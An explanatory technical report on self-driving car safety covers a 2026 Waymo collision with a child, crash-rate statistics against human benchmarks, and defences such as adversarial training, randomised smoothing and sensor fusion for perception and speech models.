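On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five cars queued at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

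The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. It therefore behaved much more safely after the impact than the Cruise car did.

Waymo says its car detected the girl immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). If so, braking removed at least 88% of the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed. The NTSB confirms that the car braked but has not published the impact speed or when the car detected her.

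Even with prompt detection, the car may have been going too fast for a street beside a school. The speed at impact depends on the initial speed u, the deceleration a and the braking distance d:

impact speed² = u² − 2ad

A car braking equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253, more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. This calculation uses Waymo's figures and assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance. The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before that point.

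The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. It may find that the car detected her as early as its sensors allowed. The remaining question would then be whether the car should have predicted that a child might be between the waiting cars.

### Failures to see and failures to respond

The cases can be sorted by the four sources of failure (deliberate attack, corruption, distribution shift, and errors in prediction, planning or control), although several have more than one cause:

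| Case | Did the car recognise the hazard? | Likely source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | It detected her but kept changing the label | Distribution shift, prediction and planning |
| Cruise, 2023 | It detected an impact but misjudged its type | Distribution shift, then planning |
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | Often not, or too late | Corruption |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures | No | Distribution shift |
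| Waymo, Bay Area lanes in May | Unclear | Distribution shift, planning or both |
| Waymo, closed lanes in October and November | Not established | Not established |
| Waymo, flooded road | Yes | Planning |
| Waymo, school buses (recalled fault) | Yes | Prediction and planning |
| Waymo, police directions | Yes, until it lost sight of the officer | Planning |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Yes, according to Waymo | Not established |

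The distribution shift entries are inferences from how unusual the situations were, because the companies have not published their training data. No attack is known to have caused any of these events, but investigators might not detect a subtle one.

Several of Waymo's failures happened after the car had recognised the important object, so more accurate detectors would have done little to prevent the school-bus fault and might not have stopped the car at the flood. These failures don't show that perception is a minor problem for Waymo, because the cause of the latest freeway incidents is unknown and most of the explanations come from the company itself. The Tesla crashes are not a fair comparison with Waymo's failures, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility.

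### Causes and near misses missing from the record

Waymo left the form's "description of the cause" field blank in its recall reports on freeways, floods and school buses. It explained the fault in detail elsewhere in the school-bus report, but in the flood report it gave no reason why the software let the car continue. Outsiders would need the sensor recordings and records of the software's internal decisions to check the company's explanations.

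The crash-reporting rule also does not cover near misses. None of the closed-lane incidents in the two freeway recalls involved a collision, so they could have stayed unknown if Waymo had not filed the recalls. NHTSA's first school-bus investigation began with a news report, according to the agency's letter to Waymo. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, according to NPR.

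Traffic tickets have not filled the gap. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver (Los Angeles Times, *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, 2025). A state law due to take effect in July 2026 will allow police to report such violations to the DMV. These reports should add to the record of illegal driving, but only for violations that an officer sees or learns about. If a car misses a pedestrian by a metre on an otherwise empty street, the evidence may exist only in the company's logs.

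## What mileage and crash statistics can establish

Researchers estimate how often a self-driving fleet fails by dividing its crashes by the miles it has driven, then compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places. Investigators can explain why a particular car failed, but their findings don't provide this rate. Most of the evidence on these rates concerns Waymo, because other US operators publish little or no mileage data.

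### Making the two records comparable

Records of human crashes come mostly from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo cites a NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Kusano et al. (2023) point out in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* that driverless companies report to NHTSA under a different standard. Until June 2025, that standard covered any physical contact, so a raw comparison would include a scraped bumper in the driverless total but usually omit it from the human total.

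To account for unreported crashes, Waymo concentrates on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are harder to overlook, and raises the recorded injury crash rate for human drivers. If 32% of these injury crashes are missing, the recorded rate is 68% of the true one, so the correction multiplies it by about 1.47. That is a large adjustment, and under-reporting may differ between cities, but even without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, compared with 82% with it.

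Location can matter more than reporting. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. It then weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles there:

benchmark = Σ w_i · r_i

Here w_i is the share of Waymo's miles in area i, and r_i is the human crash rate in that area. If people have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, a fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown gets a benchmark of 4.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo could not adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

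It is also easy to compare crash rates using the wrong unit. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so only the rate for crashed vehicles is a fair benchmark.

### Waymo's results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes these rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

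| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals can be calculated from the published rates and reductions by treating the human benchmark as exact. They cover chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong correction for under-reporting.

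The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The results for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the figures were 93 and 7. The percentage reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where the figures were 169 and 88.

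The latest peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The newer figures use the same methods but have not been peer reviewed. In June 2025, Waymo narrowed the focus of its data page to the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). That makes sense for safety, although a company that chooses which results to display can favour the flattering ones. The rates for minor crashes can still be downloaded, along with the data outsiders need to repeat the calculations.

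### Checks by insurers and outside researchers

Insurance claims data do not depend on whether a crash was reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles alone do not explain the result.

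The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes were missing. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver.

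Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The two sources' estimates differ much more for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues' benchmark includes Oakland and other nearby areas, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer, based on only five Waymo crashes. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage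 depends heavily on which area the benchmark covers.

Teoh and colleagues relied on mileage that Waymo reported itself. They also judged subjectively which crashes people would report, though they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Almost half of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in injuries, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. But they matter when estimating the effect on a whole city. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its injury rate would be about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, compared with 0.67 per million miles overall.

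A lower crash rate than human drivers is also a limited standard, because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating this average does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

### Other operators and driver assistance

US companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. For 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that people would or might have reported to the police. Without usable mileage data, they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

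*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every operator. But the mix can mislead. Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers, yet they make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in its human benchmark, because its rates of other types are even further below the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another car twice. Some of the 13 could still have begun with unnecessary braking by the Waymo, for example after a false detection.

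Crash rates with driver assistance, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), reflect the driver and the system together. Suppose that every 10,000 miles a system makes an error that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 99 out of 100 of these errors. The car will crash about once in a million miles, but without the driver it would crash 100 times as often. Drivers can also switch the system off when the road gets difficult, so the miles with it on may be easier than average.

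### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a spotless record can mean very little. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record of no deaths would still have a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / N, or about 3 / N

The US had an estimated 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Using NHTSA's (2026) figure of 1.10 for all of 2025, the fleet would need about 272 million miles.

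In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distance. Waymo now covers it in less than two years, but with a service already open to the public.

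The required distance rises with each death, to about 465 million miles with one and about 617 million with two. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the national rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that its rate was lower.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it includes them with serious injuries and gives no separate count. Without that count, the 3/N formula, which requires a record with no deaths, cannot be applied to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The IIHS study covers 50 million miles, and its reports contained no fatal crash, so the formula gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

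That bound should be compared with the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, not the number of deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes, so their record is only weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

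### Faults that a good average can hide

A driverless fleet could fail every time in one situation and still have a much lower overall injury rate than human drivers. If Waymo's cars met a particular layout of cones once every million miles, and one encounter in ten injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still 80% below the human benchmark. Even if every encounter caused an injury, the rate would be 1.67, or 56% below the benchmark. Road workers would bear most of the extra risk.

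The totals omit some failures. For example, the 11 closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November 2026 recall caused no collisions and happened on freeways, which the comparison excludes.

Software updates create a different problem, because the miles behind an average come from many versions of the system. Waymo combines the miles from all versions and points out that safety researchers have long done the same with features such as automatic emergency braking. The combined rate is a reasonable measure of the service's record so far. But a single release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, so miles driven before then could not have revealed it.

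How soon statistics can reveal a bad release depends on the type of crash. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month, which would produce around 11 injury crashes a month at its usual rate. If a release doubled that rate, the increase would probably be noticeable within a month or two. To show that one release was no deadlier than the national average, Waymo would have to drive with it unchanged for about 18 months without a death. Most of the code may stay the same between releases, so miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence about a new one, but crash totals cannot show how much.

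The 3/N rule also assumes that failures occur independently, but cars running the same software can fail together. In May 2026, seven Waymos drove into construction lanes on the same day. If failures come in groups of seven, then after N miles without a failure, the upper bound is 3/N for the rate of groups and 21/N for the rate of individual failures.

Past mileage is also a poor guide to how self-driving cars will perform in conditions they have not driven in. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this concern about Waymo because its data come only from urban roads it had mapped in advance. The cities where it operates have had little or no snow, so more miles there would provide little evidence about driving in a blizzard.

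### Deliberate attacks

A driverless fleet encounters rain and glare about as often as they occur where it drives, so its crash record includes their effects. But how often it is attacked depends on what people decide to do. If nobody has put an adversarial pattern in front of the fleet, we can't tell from its crash record whether such a pattern would fool its cars.

Zero crashes from attacks in N miles would put an upper bound only on the past rate of successful attacks per mile. That rate depends on both how often people tried and how often they succeeded, and nobody records the attempts. The rate could also rise suddenly if someone published a pattern that fooled the cars' perception. An attacker can choose the intersection, weather and time of day at which the pattern works best, and use it again on every identical car that passes.

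## Training and certifying models to resist disturbed inputs

Developers can make a perception model more robust by training it on disturbed inputs. For some disturbances, they can also obtain a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size will alter the model's answer. Both methods depend on which disturbances the developer chooses to prepare for.

### Adversarial training

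Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce the loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training first alters each example to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that larger loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the problem the attacker solves in the section on laboratory attacks, and E is the average over the training examples. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) uses the same formula for speech, with δ added to the sound wave.

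Developers usually solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four image classifiers trained on three-step attacks. Each training update therefore took roughly four gradient calculations instead of one. Three steps find only an approximate maximum, but more steps would slow training further.

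Training a model to be robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The model has to give the same answer for every small variation of an image, so it can't rely on faint details that would help it tell two classes apart.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 of its adversarially trained models. The most robust ones had these results:

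| Image collection | Largest change to each colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Under a limit of 4/255, an attacker can raise a pixel's brightness from 120 to at most 124. The best ImageNet model still loses almost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress on this measure has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

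Bunzel also found that the robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained models of the same architecture. The gap on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, although more than half of those comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one.

A model that scores well on robustness can still recognise objects differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average, while 17 other robust models agreed with people on the same images 67.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The images were deliberately difficult, so ordinary photographs would produce much less disagreement.

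### Results for driving detectors

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, then tested it on other patched objects as well. They had designed the patches on an undefended detector and added them to the images digitally. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded, with two other defences for comparison:

| Patched object | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | ObjectSeeker | AdROD |
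|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Traffic light | 72.9% | 48.3% | 51.2% | 20.2% |
| Car | 91.3% | 61.4% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 52.4% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 33.6% | 8.8% |

Adversarial training worked well for detecting stop signs but did not protect the detection of people. It lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary images from 56.2 to 53.9 and added no delay in use. A 19% miss rate would rarely matter for a tracker that drops a sign after six consecutive misses if misses were independent (0.19^6 is about 1 in 21,000). But real misses cluster, so the risk would be higher.

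AdROD, a defence proposed by Wu and colleagues, randomly generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame and merges their results, because a patch that fools one detector may not fool the others. AdROD needed no examples of attacks, but it cut detection speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A second version reduces computation by running the extra detectors only after a tracked object suddenly disappears. In a test organised by a third party, with a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, one printed patch fooled the undefended detector in 75.9% of frames, the full version in 31.0% and the second version in 34.5%.

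Training against small pixel changes may not help at all against physical objects. *SABER* (2025) retrained BEVDet, a detector that uses a bird's-eye view built from several cameras, on data that included 10% PGD examples with pixel changes of at most 8/255. Its performance still fell substantially when an adversarial object appeared in the scene. The training lasted only two passes through the data, so longer training might have helped more.

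The loss of accuracy on normal inputs can outweigh the benefit of adversarial training. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested two traffic-sign classifiers on images with adversarial shadows. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of YOLOv5-cls on these images from 56% to 69% but lowered it on normal signs from 95% to 74%. If all errors matter equally, the training helps only when more than about 60% of the signs a car meets carry such a shadow. For the second classifier, ViT-small, the break-even point is about 43%. These losses are unusually large compared with those of Wu and colleagues' detector, so the size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on the model and the training.

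### Results for speech recognisers

Early experiments on speech found smaller drawbacks. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), attacks raised a recogniser's word error rate (WER) to as much as 90%. Adversarial training lowered this to 55%, which is still too high for a clinic to use the transcripts. It also lowered the WER on ordinary speech by 1.8 percentage points.

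Many organisations now fine-tune a public model such as Whisper, meaning that they train it further on their own recordings, and keep the resulting weights private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) showed in *TransferBreaker* that this secrecy offers little protection. They designed attacks on the public models, keeping the added sound at least 27 decibels below the speech, or less than about 5% of its amplitude. These attacks raised the average WER of fine-tuned versions for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from 16.4% to 92.6%.

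Standard adversarial training helped, but left the WER too high for practical use. Nafez and colleagues argue that it tries to protect against every small change, which is too much for a model that must choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. They instead trained the private model on attacks calculated for the public one, since that is the model an attacker can inspect:

minimise over θ_private: E [ L(θ_private, x + δ_public, y) ]

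They also penalised differences between the internal representations of clean and attacked speech, and added attacks calculated from both models together. The full method lowered the average WER under attack to 27.8%.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against better attacks, within limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run any image classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often.

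Suppose the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than R can alter the answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value.

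The proof considers how an attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a change of size |δ| lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ). If σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99, a change of 0.25 lowers the probability to 0.91, and a change of 0.5 lowers it to 0.63. At about 0.58 it reaches 0.5, and another label could win. With p_B at 0.01, the formula gives the same limit:

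R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change with an L2 norm of 0.58, spread evenly over all of them, alters each value by 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

A visible sticker is far outside this limit. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and changes each colour value there by 0.5, the size of the change is √1,200 × 0.5, or about 17, which is 30 times the certified radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds the limit, with a change of 1.7. The sticker might not change the classifier's output, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

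More noise extends the certified radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a classifier that was right on 44% of unaltered images.

Smoothing is also slow, because the software has to estimate p_A by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the 95% lower bound on p_A is 0.97, and with σ at 0.25 the certified radius is 0.47. With 1,000 copies the radius is 0.69, so ten times the computation extends it by less than half. At 20 camera frames per second, even 100 copies per frame would require 2,000 runs of the network every second.

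The method suits speech less well, since noisy copies of a long recording may produce many different transcripts and no clear majority. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adapted it to speech recognisers, describing it as a way to turn the problem of resisting attacks into one of handling white noise. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) tried it on a small version of Whisper. The word error rate under a PGD attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the rate on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. Stronger noise increased both error rates.

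### Certificates against patches

Certified defences against patches assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can change the pixels there by any amount. One approach classifies narrow vertical strips of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose there are 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide and starting at a different column. A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 of them. At worst, it moves 49 votes from "stop sign" to the strongest rival, which narrows the lead by 98. If "stop sign" leads by more than 98 votes, no patch of that width can change the result.

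A drawback of this guarantee is that a strip 20 pixels wide often shows too little of an object to identify it. The developer must also assume a maximum patch size, and usually a single patch. The guarantee may not cover several separate stickers, and it would not cover a shadow across the whole sign or camouflage covering a car.

ObjectSeeker applies a related idea to detectors. It hides different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version. If one version hides the patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object. This works poorly when the patch is on the object itself, because hiding the patch also hides much of the object. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker made no difference to attacks on cars and little difference to attacks on stop signs.

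The defence barely affected accuracy on ordinary images, but it took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector. On Wu and colleagues' onboard computer, it would take about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 30 mph travels 19 metres.

### Training for ordinary disturbances

To prepare a model for fog, blur or background noise, developers usually rely on augmentation, which adds randomly disturbed copies of the training data:

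minimise over θ: E [ average over t of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

Here t is a random disturbance, such as simulated rain. Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst disturbance in a set, whereas augmentation improves its average performance across disturbances. Augmentation takes much less computation because it doesn't search for the worst case, but a rare disturbance has little influence on the average, even if it is harmful.

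Adversarial examples can augment training data. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) used them to lower the average WER on a test with noise and microphone distortion from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the improvement came from the hardest recordings, while the WER on clean speech rose from 3.21% to 3.51%.

Augmentation can't supply situations that nobody thought to simulate. Developers of self-driving cars therefore search fleet recordings for rare cases, label them and retrain the model. Sudden braking, disagreement between sensors and interventions by a safety driver can help identify these cases. Larger fleets encounter them more often. Suppose a particular layout of traffic cones occurs once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet, which drove 17 million miles a month in early 2026, should encounter it about 17 times a month. A test fleet that drives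 100,000 miles a month should encounter it about once every ten months.

Training on Waymo's large collection of rare scenes barely improved a simple planner, though that planner may have been too limited to learn more from them. The evidence for broad training data is stronger in speech, where Whisper made about half as many errors on telephone conversations as a model trained on audiobooks. The two models also differ in design, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

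### Vision-language models as perceivers

Vision-language models learn from large, varied collections of images and text, which might make them harder to fool than a network trained only on road signs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six of them. Without further training, the models recognised at most 31% of traffic signs, so the team fine-tuned them on driving images.

The fine-tuned vision-language models lost between 9 and 16 percentage points of accuracy on signs with adversarial shadows, while the two conventional classifiers lost 39 and 73 points. The best vision-language model, NVILA-8B, fell from 99% to between 86% and 91%, depending on whether it was trained on one task or three, although the study's overview gives its accuracy under attack as about 98%. The vision-language models also resisted deceptive road patches and vehicle camouflage better than conventional networks did.

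The study reports no attack designed for the vision-language models. The camouflage came from earlier research on detectors such as YOLOv3, a close relative of the conventional detector in the comparison, so it may have transferred better to that detector. The results are encouraging for cars facing an existing attack, but they don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who had studied them.

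Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. NVILA took 80 milliseconds per image, within the usual target of 100, while an older model, LLaVA-7B, took 851. Both times come from a data-centre processor that uses far more power than most onboard computers can draw.

### Whether robustness carries over

Robustness to noise gives only limited protection against attacks. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that training with noise made most speech recognisers somewhat harder to attack, but some designs improved only slightly. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) notes that Whisper copes well with natural noise but is highly vulnerable to sounds crafted to fool it. Conversely, adversarial training in the 2020 speech experiment helped only slightly against white noise.

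Even protection against attacks tends to be specific to the type of attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on examples from one attack can overfit a model to that attack, which is why AutoAttack combines several. The detector trained on patched stop signs became much less effective when Wu and colleagues replaced the solid patches with semi-transparent patterns over the whole sign.

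General-purpose image processing does no better. MohajerAnsari and colleagues applied six simple defences, including image compression and random cropping, to the two sign classifiers. None raised accuracy on shadowed signs by more than 2.3 percentage points, and cropping lowered it by 25 points on one classifier.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Many published defences seemed to work because they disrupted the attacker's search, but they left the model's weaknesses in place. JPEG compression, for example, rounds off small differences in an image. A tiny change to one pixel may then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist, and a different search may find them.

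Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that such steps can make a defence look robust when it isn't. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* follows their advice in its tests. If a processing step has no usable gradient, the attack calculates the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. The attack averages the gradient over 16 runs if the defence adds random noise.

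An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. Nafez and colleagues tested one in which the attacker trains a substitute model with the same defence and designs the attack on that model. Training on attacks calculated for the public model gave only limited protection, even with the penalty on internal differences. Adding attacks calculated from both models improved the protection substantially, but somewhat reduced robustness to attacks designed on the public model.

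A standard set of attacks is therefore only a minimum test, though it does catch some overestimates of robustness. One classifier that Reznik and colleagues used was right on 46.5% of images under a 100-step PGD attack but only 42.2% under AutoAttack. For speech, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) found that the relative strength of attacks varied considerably between architectures, so an attack that fails on one recogniser may have been a poor choice for that design.

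Two checks can reveal a faulty robustness evaluation. An attack that may change the image without limit should have a success rate near 100%, and if it doesn't, the attack's search is broken. An attack with full knowledge of the model should also do at least as well as one that sees only the model's outputs. If it does worse, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.

Researchers who break defences have good reason to doubt new claims, because, as Cohen and colleagues note, stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had no certificate. Some developers now plan for a well-informed attacker. Wu and colleagues, for instance, assume that a strong attacker knows everything about AdROD except the random numbers it draws while driving. A convincing test for a car would also put a printed patch, designed to fool the defended detector, in front of a complete vehicle.

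## Redundant sensors, failure monitors and safe fallback in vehicles

Training makes perception errors rarer but does not eliminate them. To handle the rest, developers add sensors that can compensate for one another, software that monitors for failures, and a plan for what the car does when it can no longer drive safely.

### Combining the sensors

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the detectors' lists of objects. Other designs feed data from all the sensors into one network. Such a network can use evidence that is too weak for a single detector, such as a few lidar points that coincide with a blurred shape in the camera image. But it has to learn how much weight to give each sensor, which changes with distance and weather.

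Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025), in *SAMFusion*, made the balance between lidar and radar depend on distance:

combined signal = w(d) · lidar + (1 − w(d)) · radar

The weight w falls with distance d from the car, at a rate the network learns, so radar counts for more far away. The system also has an ordinary camera and a gated camera, which lights the scene with near-infrared pulses and can exclude light scattered back by fog. In dense fog, the system's average precision for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away was 17.2 points higher than the next best method's. Some of this gain probably comes from the gated camera, which most fusion systems lack.

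An extra sensor can also make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar. The camera helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or even lowered the score, because snow and rain covered parts of the lens. They then trained the network to estimate the reliability, R, of each part of the image on a scale from 0 to 1, and to weaken the unreliable parts:

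adjusted image signal = image signal × (0.2 + 0.8R)

A fully obscured part keeps a fifth of its strength. With this change, adding the camera raised average precision by up to 7.4 points.

### When both sensors miss the same object

Suppose two sensors each miss an object once in 1,000 times. If their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million times. But if 10% of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors, both miss it about once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula:

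P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is each sensor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the sensors' misses. When p is small, even a weak correlation makes the first term much larger than the second.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation for pairs of image classifiers. It was between 0.57 and 0.74 when both networks saw the same small images of letters or everyday objects. Training them on different images lowered it (from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters), but giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.24. At that correlation, if each network missed one time in 1,000, both would miss together about one time in 4,000.

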